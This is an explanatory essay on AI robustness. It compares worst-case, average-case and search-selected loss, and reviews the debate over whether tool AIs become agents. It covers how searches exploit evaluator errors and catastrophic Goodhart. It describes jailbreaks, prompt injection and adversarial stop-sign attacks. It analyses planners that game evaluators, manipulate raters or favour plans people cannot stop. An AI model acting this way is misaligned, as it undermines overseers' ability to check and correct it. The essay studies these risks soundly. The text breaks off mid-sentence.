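# How robust AI systems must be against adversaries, compared with cooperative use

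## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust, and against what?

The robustness of an AI system is how well it keeps working as intended across a stated set of inputs, or when inputs are chosen in a stated way. An input is whatever the system receives and responds to, such as a photograph, a typed question, or a pair of addresses. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines robustness more loosely as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". That definition doesn't specify the circumstances, and the same system can pass or fail depending on which ones are chosen.

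Researchers have not agreed on a definition of robustness. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a literature survey, found the concept ill-defined, with two main branches: robustness to attacks and robustness to natural disturbances. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) splits any application into a system, a task and an environment. It treats robustness as relative and a matter of degree, so one system can be more robust than another at a given task in a given environment, but no system is robust outright. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) also calls robustness relative, and adds that clear formal definitions are scarce outside research on attacks, where researchers specify exactly how far an attacker may alter an image.

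### The parts of a route planner

When a driver types a destination into a route planner, one part of the program, the generator, proposes candidate routes. Another part, the evaluator, scores each route, for example by predicted travel time, and the program keeps the route with the best score. A search is any process that produces many candidates and keeps those that score best, and its optimisation pressure is how strongly it selects for high scores. In a large AI system, the generator may be a model that writes plans, programs or texts, and the evaluator may be a reward model, a second model that learned from human judgements how to score them.

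Predicted travel time is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the driver wants, which is to arrive safely and on time. A proxy can go wrong in two ways. The prediction may be false, for example because the map still shows a bridge that closed last month. Or the prediction may be accurate but leave out something the driver cares about, such as the danger of driving through a ford in January on the quickest route.

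A tool returns an answer or a score and leaves the action to its user, while an agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), used Google Maps to explain the difference. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would score highest on some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent executes the action. A planner that displays a route is therefore a tool, but it becomes an agent if it is connected to the steering of a driverless car. Karnofsky made the distinction to argue that tools are safer, and others replied to his argument the same year.

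A utility maximiser is an idealised agent that takes whichever available option scores highest on a fixed measure of value. Real route planners are far from this ideal because they only compare some routes on a map. A maximiser that measured only travel time and had access to a telephone could also make a hoax call to clear the motorway, and it would do so if that saved a minute.

### Four choosers of inputs

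Inputs that arise by chance are the mildest test of robustness, because weather, traffic and sensor noise produce them without regard to where the system errs. They can still be difficult. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the stop signs that a driverless car may meet: tilted ones, half-hidden ones, one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, and one on somebody's shirt. The mix of inputs can also change after training, which researchers call distribution shift. *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the example of a medical model trained on patients at a few hospitals and then used at many. Even so, rare inputs stay rare when they arise by chance, because nobody is searching for the ones that cause errors.

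A cooperative user wants the system to succeed, and corrects or discards bad outputs. For example, a driver using a route planner types the address properly and picks another route if the planner proposes one through a field. The remaining errors are mostly ones the driver cannot see.

An adversary is anyone or anything that chooses inputs to make the system fail or serve another goal. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US military, described visual alterations to a stop sign that made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human would have had no trouble reading it. A resident who wants less traffic could attack a route planner by carrying a bag of phones slowly down the street, so that the planner registers a jam. Attacks on language models are often jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to do what its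 developer forbids, while a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. An attack is adaptive if the attacker changes the method in response to how the defence works.

Finally, a search inside the system itself can choose the inputs. The candidate routes are the evaluator's inputs, and the search passes on whichever scores best. Nobody intends harm, but if the evaluator's map shows the closed bridge as open, routes over the bridge look quick and rise to the top of the list. The search selects errors that raise a candidate's score, much as an adversary looking for them would.

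### Three standards of loss

The right way to add up failures depends on who or what chooses the inputs. The loss $\ell(x)$ measures how badly the system does on input $x$. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The expected loss is

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(x)].$$

Average-case performance is the loss $\ell$ averaged over many inputs drawn from the distribution $D$, which sets how often each input appears. This measure works well when inputs vary by chance, and fairly well for cooperative users, since their habits shape $D$ and their corrections lower $\ell$.

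The worst-case loss is

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A}\, \ell(x).$$

The standard for robustness against an adversary is the system's highest loss on any input in the allowed set $A$, regardless of how often that input occurs in ordinary use.

The search-selected loss is

$$L_{\text{search}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\hat{x}_n)], \qquad \hat{x}_n = \arg\max_{x \in \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}} s(x).$$

The generator proposes $n$ candidates, the evaluator gives each a score $s$, and we keep the candidate with the highest score. We then take the true loss $\ell$ on that candidate and average it over repeated runs. The number $n$ measures the strength of the search. The score $s$ is the proxy, and $\ell$ records what people care about. If the two always agreed, a stronger search could only help.

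A small example shows how much the standards can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes, and all are fine except one, which crosses the closed bridge. The evaluator's map shows the bridge as open, so the evaluator gives this route the highest score. The loss is 1 if the driver ends up at the barrier and 0 otherwise.

- For a route that somebody picks at random, the expected loss is 0.001.
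- For an adversary free to pick any route, the worst-case loss is 1.
- For a search that draws $n$ different routes at random and keeps the top scorer, the loss is $n/1000$, because the search ends at the barrier whenever the bad route is in the draw. That makes 0.001 for a single draw, 0.1 for a hundred and 1 for the full thousand.

The planner and its one error are the same throughout. If the evaluator instead gave the bad route the lowest score, a search over two or more routes would never return it. The search-selected loss would fall to zero, but the worst-case loss would still be 1. A strong search therefore resembles an adversary only when the evaluator scores a candidate too highly.

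Research on image classifiers usually mixes the average with the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets the ordinary loss beside the robust one. For a classifier $h$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the ordinary loss is 1 if $h(x) \neq y$. The robust loss is 1 if any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$ makes $h(x+\delta) \neq y$. Researchers then average over a collection of test images:

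$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{I}\,[h(x+\delta) \neq y]\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if not. In words, this is the share of ordinary images that some allowed change can spoil. The share that survives is called robust accuracy.

Some standards fall between average-case and worst-case robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) introduces a tolerance $\rho$ and counts an image as a failure only if more than a share $\rho$ of the possible changes fool the classifier. With $\rho = 0.01$, an image passes if at most 1% of the changes fool the classifier. The argument for the tolerance is that worst-case training treats every change alike and so overcompensates for rare events. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes a similar idea in terms of the attacker. The usual adversary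 searches the whole allowed set for the most damaging change, while a "lazy" adversary only fixes the set and a probability for each change in it, then draws one at random.

Whether such a tolerance is reasonable depends on whether failures happen by accident or an attacker causes them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who can create the conditions that trigger it. Tolerating one failure in a hundred is sensible when the cause is sensor noise, but it leaves the system vulnerable to an attacker who can trigger that failure deliberately.

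The worst-case standard also depends heavily on the set $A$, which comes from the threat model. A threat model describes an adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of system, and the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs. For the route planner, one threat model might describe a resident with ten phones and a free afternoon, and another a government that can alter the map data.

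Much of the academic work defines $A$ as all images within a small numerical distance of the original. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) object that most real attackers either cannot make changes that small or have no reason to keep them that small. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection using malware, which does not need to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector. A proof of robustness over the wrong set is of little use to the owner of a deployed system. Evtimov and colleagues add that perfect security is usually out of reach, so the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A maximum over $A$ does not account for the attacker's costs unless the threat model includes a budget in $A$.

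### Safety and security

Engineers in older fields distinguish accidental harm from intentional harm, and call protection against the first safety and protection against the second security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI and illustrates it with an example. Alice sends Bob a text over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text by a public rule. If noise garbles a letter, the checksum Bob computes no longer matches the one Alice sent, so he knows something went wrong. But if Eve wants to deceive Bob, she can rewrite the text and attach a new checksum that matches it, and Bob's check won't reveal the change. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which requires a secret key that Eve does not have.

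Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security somewhat differently. They define safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Safety work mostly minimises an expected loss, while security work is a minimax game in which the designer tries to minimise the maximum loss an adversary can inflict. A failure can therefore matter for security even when it poses little danger. Critics of jailbreak research said that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken chatbot gave were too naive to be useful. That is a fair point about safety, but the guardrail was meant to hold and it still failed. Qi and colleagues think such failures are worth studying in themselves, because later models will have more dangerous information to reveal.

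In practice, safety and security overlap. DARPA called attacks like the one on the stop sign an "acute safety challenge", and a crash caused by such an attack is both a safety and a security failure. Qi and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case in the grey area, where casual users supply hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. A search that exploits its own evaluator is even harder to classify. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because nobody intends the harm, and the same reasoning would put this kind of search there too. But the expected-loss methods usually used for safety assume that inputs don't depend on the system's errors, and such a search violates that assumption.

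Institutions have mostly treated safety and security separately. NIST's AI risk framework, which is now being revised, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity guidance for security. It places robustness with accuracy under a third characteristic, "valid and reliable". The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, and it doesn't cover other flaws such as inaccuracy. NIST has also drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI and scheduled a workshop to discuss it in January 2026. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the profile as separate from the risk framework.

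Research funders have made the same division. The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, listed robustness among the kinds of safety it would fund but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA's *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded defences against adversaries, so a proposal on "robustness" could be eligible at one agency but not the other.

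Aviation already treats accidents and attackers separately, with maintenance standards for one, passenger screening for the other, and different experts in charge of each. Qi and colleagues also give an example of a regulator expecting one to cover the other. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. Conversely, an organisation preoccupied with determined attackers may discard an inexpensive safeguard because they can get round it, even though it would have prevented accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues group unusual events and adversaries together under robustness, and suggest that systems built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with unusual events.

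A route planner for commuters, a malware detector and a reward model that scores millions of candidate answers could all have the same expected loss. That figure would be nearly enough to judge the planner, but nearly useless for judging the detector. Requiring every system to meet a worst-case standard would reject many that serve their users well, while an average-case standard would pass some that fail the first time a person or an automated search looks for a failure. Which standard should designers and regulators apply to which systems?

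## Why can a harmless tool become dangerous when a search is built on it?

The right standard for a system can change even if the system doesn't. A program that scores plans may serve a careful user well for years. But once somebody writes a few lines of code to run a million plans through it and keep the one with the highest score, even its rarest errors can determine which plan is chosen.

### Three parts without a goal

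A search built on a predictor has three parts: an evaluator, a generator and a loop. The predictor serves as the evaluator. It takes a plan and returns a number that forecasts how well the plan would turn out, but it doesn't propose plans or act on the number. The generator produces plans, perhaps by randomly altering old ones, and cannot tell good plans from bad. The loop passes each plan to the predictor, keeps the plan if its number beats the best so far, and gets another from the generator. Many loops also return the best plan so far to the generator, so that the next plans are variations on it.

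After $n$ plans, the loop holds the one with the highest score $s$. A utility maximiser with a measure of value $U$ and a set of options $O$ takes

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in O} U(x).$$

The assembled program follows the same rule as the maximiser, with the predictor's score as $U$ and the plans the generator suggested as $O$, so it picks exactly what the maximiser would pick. Yet none of the program's parts has a goal. The predictor would return the same numbers if nobody compared them, and the loop would keep the largest number whatever the numbers measured.

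The loop resembles a maximiser only in how it chooses among candidates. It halts after its last plan, and doesn't resist shutdown or acquire more computers to run for longer. A maximiser would do these things if they were among its options and raised $U$. But a candidate plan can include the same actions, and the loop keeps that plan if the predictor scores it highly.

### A search for faster ambulances

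Suppose a city wants its ambulances to reach patients sooner. An analyst builds a scorer that estimates the average response time under any plan. The current average is 9.0 minutes. The scorer was trained on dispatch records, which measure response time from when a dispatcher logs the call, while a patient's wait starts when the patient dials. Dispatchers currently log every call immediately, so the two times agree and the scorer's estimates closely match the past data. Its estimates are unreliable only for plans that change when dispatchers log calls.

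A manager brings three plans to the scorer, and later a colleague runs a search over a million. The numbers might look like this:

| Plan | Where it came from | Predicted response (minutes) | Patient's real wait (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New station in the east | Manager | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Extra crews on weekend nights | Manager | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Green lights for ambulances | Manager | 8.6 | 8.6 |
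| Log a call only when a crew is free | Search, first round | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Log a call when the ambulance arrives | Search, later rounds | 0.0 | 11.0 |

The manager correctly picks the new station. The blind spot does no harm because managers know what ambulances are for, and no manager would think of shortening response times by delaying the paperwork, so the scorer never receives such a plan.

The colleague's generator has no such understanding. It recombines budgets, shift patterns and dispatch rules at random. Suppose one plan in 10,000 delays the logging of calls. Three random plans would include one of these with a probability of about 0.0003, but a million would include about a hundred. If the best plan that logs calls promptly brings the average down to 7.0 minutes, a plan that delays logging until a crew is free still beats it, with a predicted 6.0. Patients would actually wait longer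 than before under that plan, because dispatchers can't rank calls by urgency before logging them.

The loop then returns this plan to the generator to vary. Logging the calls even later scores better, so after some rounds the search produces a plan to log each call as the ambulance arrives, which has a predicted response time of zero.

The scorer gives a plan the same score whether it comes from the manager or from the search. Only the way of choosing plans has changed, but that makes a previously unnoticed error matter more. A stronger search generally makes the problem worse, though how much worse depends on how the errors are distributed.

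### Karnofsky's case for tools

Anyone who read the winning ambulance plan would reject it, and Karnofsky's case for tools relies largely on people checking plans in this way. He was writing for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected advanced AI to be a utility maximiser and was trying to design a safe utility function for it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred experts had checked the function, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way.

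A tool restores a person's chance to reject or change a plan before acting on it. A driver who dislikes the route that Google Maps displays can change the settings or ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking the driver. An advanced tool would likewise calculate the best action from a fixed set of data, then display it with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that also scored well. For the ambulance plan, it would show unlogged calls piling up.

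Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He also thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from whatever follows it. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead.

The year before, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had argued over the same idea by email. Karnofsky sent Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, a sketch of the code for a very advanced Google Maps. It predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. This is the ambulance search with a display at the end. Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program, which queried the predictor repeatedly and acted on the answers, would turn it into a powerful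 optimiser. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably easy, but compared it to letting Google Maps drive one's car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more about a greedy owner using the tool to gain power.

### Does displaying a plan make it safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied to Karnofsky that the difficult parts of an advanced planner are the same whether it displays plans or executes them. Both versions need a model of the world, a measure of what the user wants and a way to find good plans without trying them all. A mistake in any of these produces bad plans in both versions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. The commenter granted that tools might be somewhat safer, but argued that correct mathematics for a tool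 isn't much easier to find than for an agent.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could follow the display. If someone asks why a chess computer recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cure, its users may not be able to check what the resulting protein does. Designers could make the search favor plans that people find understandable, but it would then be selecting plans partly for how people react to them.

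Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that an effective plan from a very capable system would probably be a long series of emails, payments and computer commands, so its reader would depend almost entirely on a summary. Someone would have to define a good summary, and that definition would take the place of the utility function, with as much room for error. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, a plan that alters people until they agree would meet the definition. People can't solve the problem by comparing sample summaries unless they already know what the plans would do. Armstrong thought that practising on toy problems and making spot checks would help a little.

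Armstrong added that a plan achieves nothing if its users abandon it halfway. A search for plans that succeed will therefore favour plans that people won't want to stop, or won't be able to stop until it is too late.

Much of the disagreement comes down to what the score measures, as some of the comments on Armstrong's post brought out. Let $V$ be the value of what eventually happens. A designer could score a plan $x$ in two ways:

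$$s_{\text{done}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{people carry out } x], \qquad s_{\text{shown}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{people are shown } x].$$

$s_{\text{done}}$ is calculated as if people will carry the plan out, so attractive wording doesn't raise it. Wording matters a great deal to $s_{\text{shown}}$, because a frank account of an unpleasant side effect makes people less likely to go ahead, which lowers the score. Karnofsky was describing a tool that uses $s_{\text{done}}$, and he was right that nothing in such a tool selects for trickery. Armstrong's seductive plans would arise only under a score closer to $s_{\text{shown}}$.

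But choosing $s_{\text{done}}$ isn't enough. The ambulance scorer uses it, and the search still found the blind spot. Designers can also end up with $s_{\text{shown}}$ without choosing it. If people rate the plans a model displays, and training reinforces whatever earns high ratings, then training selects for the plans' effect on the raters. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky that a model trained on such feedback might learn to make plans that get good ratings, even if the plans aren't good.

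Displaying information can also change the world when nothing selects the information for that effect. The independent writer Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that many drivers follow the routes shown by navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze. The recommendations therefore change the traffic they are meant to help drivers avoid. If every driver takes the route that would be quickest for a single car, all of them can end up slower than if some had gone another way.

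### Is the danger in the planner or in the plan?

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to consider a planner that takes any goal and any situation, even a hypothetical one, and writes a plan. To Ngo, this seemed different from an agent that pursues goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But if a user enters the real world as the hypothetical situation, the planner produces plans for the real world without any internal change. Yudkowsky called it "only one line of outer shell command away" from being an agent.

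Scott Alexander illustrated this on the blog Astral Codex Ten with an imaginary text predictor that is infinitely good at its job. If a user asks it to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did next, it can only get the story right by modelling that superintelligence accurately. Somebody would then only need to connect that model to a device that can act. Alexander thought this might never happen, since the predictor isn't trying to make the connection itself. As he understood it, Yudkowsky feared that training could make the connection by accident, if acting on the model earned more reward than predicting text.

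Ngo answered that proportions matter. He suggested that developers could perhaps train a planner so that 99% of its work went into the problem and 1% into manipulating the people who carry out the plan, for instance by only allowing it to output short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs microscopic machines. He also thought the length of the plan didn't matter, because the danger comes with the work of finding it. A program that prints an instruction to go and save the world is perfectly safe, but it is useless because no work went into finding the plan.

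*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a dialogue based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, makes a similar argument that doesn't involve an agent. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it was to work, many of the plans near the top would involve acquiring money, equipment and influence, since these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them without limit are bad for other people, so a careful reader of the ranking would have to reject a great many plans before reaching one that was both effective and harmless.

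In the comments, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The same argument then leads to a false conclusion, since chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo guessed that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and asked what makes curing cancer different.

The three-part mechanism suggests that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to its danger, and that the range of actions the generator can propose and the number of errors the evaluator makes over that range matter more. A chess engine's generator proposes only legal moves, so it never proposes drugging the opponent. A proof can be checked line by line, which leaves few errors for a search to exploit. A plan for curing cancer or founding a company can include almost any action, and its evaluator has to predict how people will respond. One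 commenter made a similar suggestion, that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at any particular level of difficulty, and nobody in the exchange could say exactly where it does.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep them as tools. Gwern gives an economic reason and a reason to do with learning.

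The economic reason is that people want results, and advice is only a step towards them. A driver would rather arrive than receive good directions. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

With $h = 0.5$, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. A trading firm whose staff must approve every order will therefore lose to one that doesn't require approval. Human approval can also stop improving the result. In chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes began to decide games around 2007, and people limited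 themselves to preparing openings.

A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described the same progression in everyday work. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers prove reliable, lets it act with as little supervision as possible. The administrator learned to do this without making a mess only through long experience and many errors.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own questions needs fewer of them. A model that has to locate a boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length needs about a thousand examples if the points are random. If it can choose each point, it needs only about ten, because it can halve the remaining range every time. Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which reached professional level by learning to predict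 human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

This argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the essay's title. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside the computation, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem. A program can take these actions and still only display its answer. AlphaGo could learn by playing millions of games and then only recommend moves to a human player. Better learning justifies using search and trial and error in training, but not, by itself, letting the finished system act on the world.

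The history of language models since 2023 is a fair test of both arguments. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, had learned mostly by predicting text that people had written. It did very little on its own initiative, and it was far more general than earlier systems. Its generality counted against the strong form of the learning argument, since predicting a fixed body of text had produced a more general system than AlphaGo's example would suggest.

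Later the same month, a programmer released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. It asked the model for steps towards a user's goal, carried out a step such as a web search, and fed the result back to the model. It worked poorly at first, often repeating itself without making progress, but it became enormously popular within weeks. Tallinn's master program had turned out to be easy to write and, contrary to what Karnofsky expected, very tempting.

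Part of the improvement came from the kind of training Gwern had in mind. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, by rewarding a text predictor for correct answers in mathematics and programming, which made it far better at both. That year Anthropic and OpenAI released coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that edit files, run tests, read the error messages and try again. Earlier assistants had mostly suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept, but by 2026 many programmers were handing over whole jobs and reviewing the result. A coding agent has the same three parts as the ambulance search, with the model as generator and the tests as evaluator. If the tests are incomplete, code that passes them can still be wrong.

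The economic argument has held up well in programming, where approving each step was slow. But programming is a favourable case, because tests are easy to run and programmers can undo most mistakes. Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change elsewhere, and Eric Drexler has argued that narrow services can win out economically without becoming general agents. The learning argument looks about half right. Models got most of their general knowledge from prediction, and trial and error then made them much better at using it. R1 could still have served as a tool that only displayed its answers. Companies connected such models to files, browsers and other programs mainly to meet the demand for finished work.

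### Where does the system end?

A calculator inside a program that maximises profit is still a tool, because its answer depends only on the sum it is given. The program as a whole is a maximiser, so whether "the system" is a tool depends on how much the system includes. The same is true of a language model, which can answer a question about trains in one program and book the tickets in another without any change to the model.

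People can be part of the system as well. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having a planner's users read a DNA sequence and retype it into an email to the laboratory instead of letting the planner send it. If the city council adopts whichever ambulance plan is ranked first, the council carries out the step the programmers left out. A human reader makes the system safer only if they can recognise a bad plan and are free to reject it. Gwern expects users to check less as they come to trust a tool more, so this protection may weaken as the tool's record improves.

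Karnofsky points out that programmers can separate calculation from execution, but they can also reconnect the two. A programmer who can replace an instruction to execute with an instruction to display can change it back, and anyone with access to a scorer can run it inside a search loop that its builder never intended. The analyst who tested the ambulance scorer on plans from managers learned how it performs for managers, but not whether it is safe to release. Before releasing it, the analyst would have to test it inside the strongest search that somebody is likely to build around it, or else control who can build one.

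## How much more does a stronger search exploit the errors of its evaluator?

The ambulance scorer had one large blind spot, and a search over a million plans found it. But a search will also exploit an evaluator with no blind spots if its scores contain random error. How fast the damage grows with the size of the search depends mainly on how big the rarest errors are and whether the plans with those errors are also bad.

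### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an analyst compares $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has a true value $v_i$ and gets the score $s_i = v_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero. The analyst picks the plan with the highest score, $w$, while the best plan is really $b$. The score of $w$ is at least as high as the score of $b$, and no plan is worth more than $b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[s_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s_b] = v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_w].$$

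On average, the chosen plan is worth no more than its score, and usually less, even though no single score is biased. A plan is chosen partly because it is good and partly because its error was favourable, and the favourable error doesn't improve the outcome. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

The curse is easiest to measure when all the plans are equally good. If every true value is zero and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the winner's score is pure error, and its average is $a(n) = \mathbb{E}[\max(e_1, \dots, e_n)]$.

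| Number of plans | Average inflation $a(n)$ | Upper limit $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The upper limit comes from a short calculation. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,a(n)} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i e_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t e_i}\big] = n\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $a(n) \le \ln n / t + t/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The inflation therefore grows very slowly with $n$. A search over a million plans inflates the winner's score only one and a half times as much as a search over a thousand.

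The curse is weaker when the plans differ in value, because a clearly better plan can win without luck. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper reports that, with three plans, the average disappointment is 0.85 if the plans are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of a mistake in its simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than that paper reported.

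The remedy is to discount high scores in proportion to how noisy they are. If true values vary normally around $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and errors have variance $\sigma^2$, then a plan with score $s$ has an expected true value of

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - m).$$

With $\tau = \sigma$, half of the amount by which any score exceeds the average is luck. If all the scores are equally noisy, discounting them for this luck keeps the analyst from expecting too much but doesn't change which plan ranks first. If some scores are noisier than others, the discount lowers the noisy ones more, so a plan with a modest score and good evidence can overtake one with a very high score and very little evidence.

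Under these assumptions, a larger search still finds a better plan on average. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the best-scoring plan is worth an average of 1.1 in a search of 10 plans, 2.3 in a search of 1,000, and 3.4 in a search of a million. In each case, the plan's average score is twice its average value.

The evaluator's errors waste computation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves that if scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, a search over $n$ candidates gains $\rho\,a(n)$, compared with $a(n)$ under a perfect evaluator. An evaluator with $\rho = 0.5$ therefore needs nearly 600 candidates to do as well as a perfect evaluator does with 10. The required number approaches $n^{1/\rho^2}$ for very large searches, but that formula greatly overestimates it here, giving 10,000.

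### When the rarest errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors do limited damage because very large ones almost never occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how much this rarity matters. They write the score as $U = V + X$, the true value plus an error, and study the error's tail $\bar F(x)$, the probability that the error exceeds $x$. The tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that $e^{kx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $k > 0$. Otherwise the tail is light.

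Suppose the true values of plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In one case, the evaluator's errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, the errors have a heavy tail, and the probability that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The table gives the average true value of all plans that score above a cut-off. A stronger search can find plans above a higher cut-off.

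| Cut-off score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, true value makes up about half of a plan's score, even among the highest-scoring plans, but fewer than one plan in a trillion scores above 10. With heavy-tailed errors, about one plan in a hundred scores above 10, nearly always because of a single huge error. Because the error is independent of the true value, a plan with a huge error is no better on average than one picked at random. Mild selection therefore helps when errors are heavy-tailed, but strong selection removes the benefit.

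Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general for independent errors. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of plans scoring above $t$ falls back to the average of all plans as $t$ grows, so in the limit the optimisation achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. They name the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

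Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to limit such failures with a penalty. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ measures, in units called nats, how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one. The hope is that a model that stays close to $\pi_0$ will stay where the reward model is accurate.

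Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the rewards have a heavy tail. Leave the model unchanged, except that outputs with a reward above $t$ now appear with probability $c/t$. This raises the average reward by about $c$, however large $t$ is. The divergence is roughly

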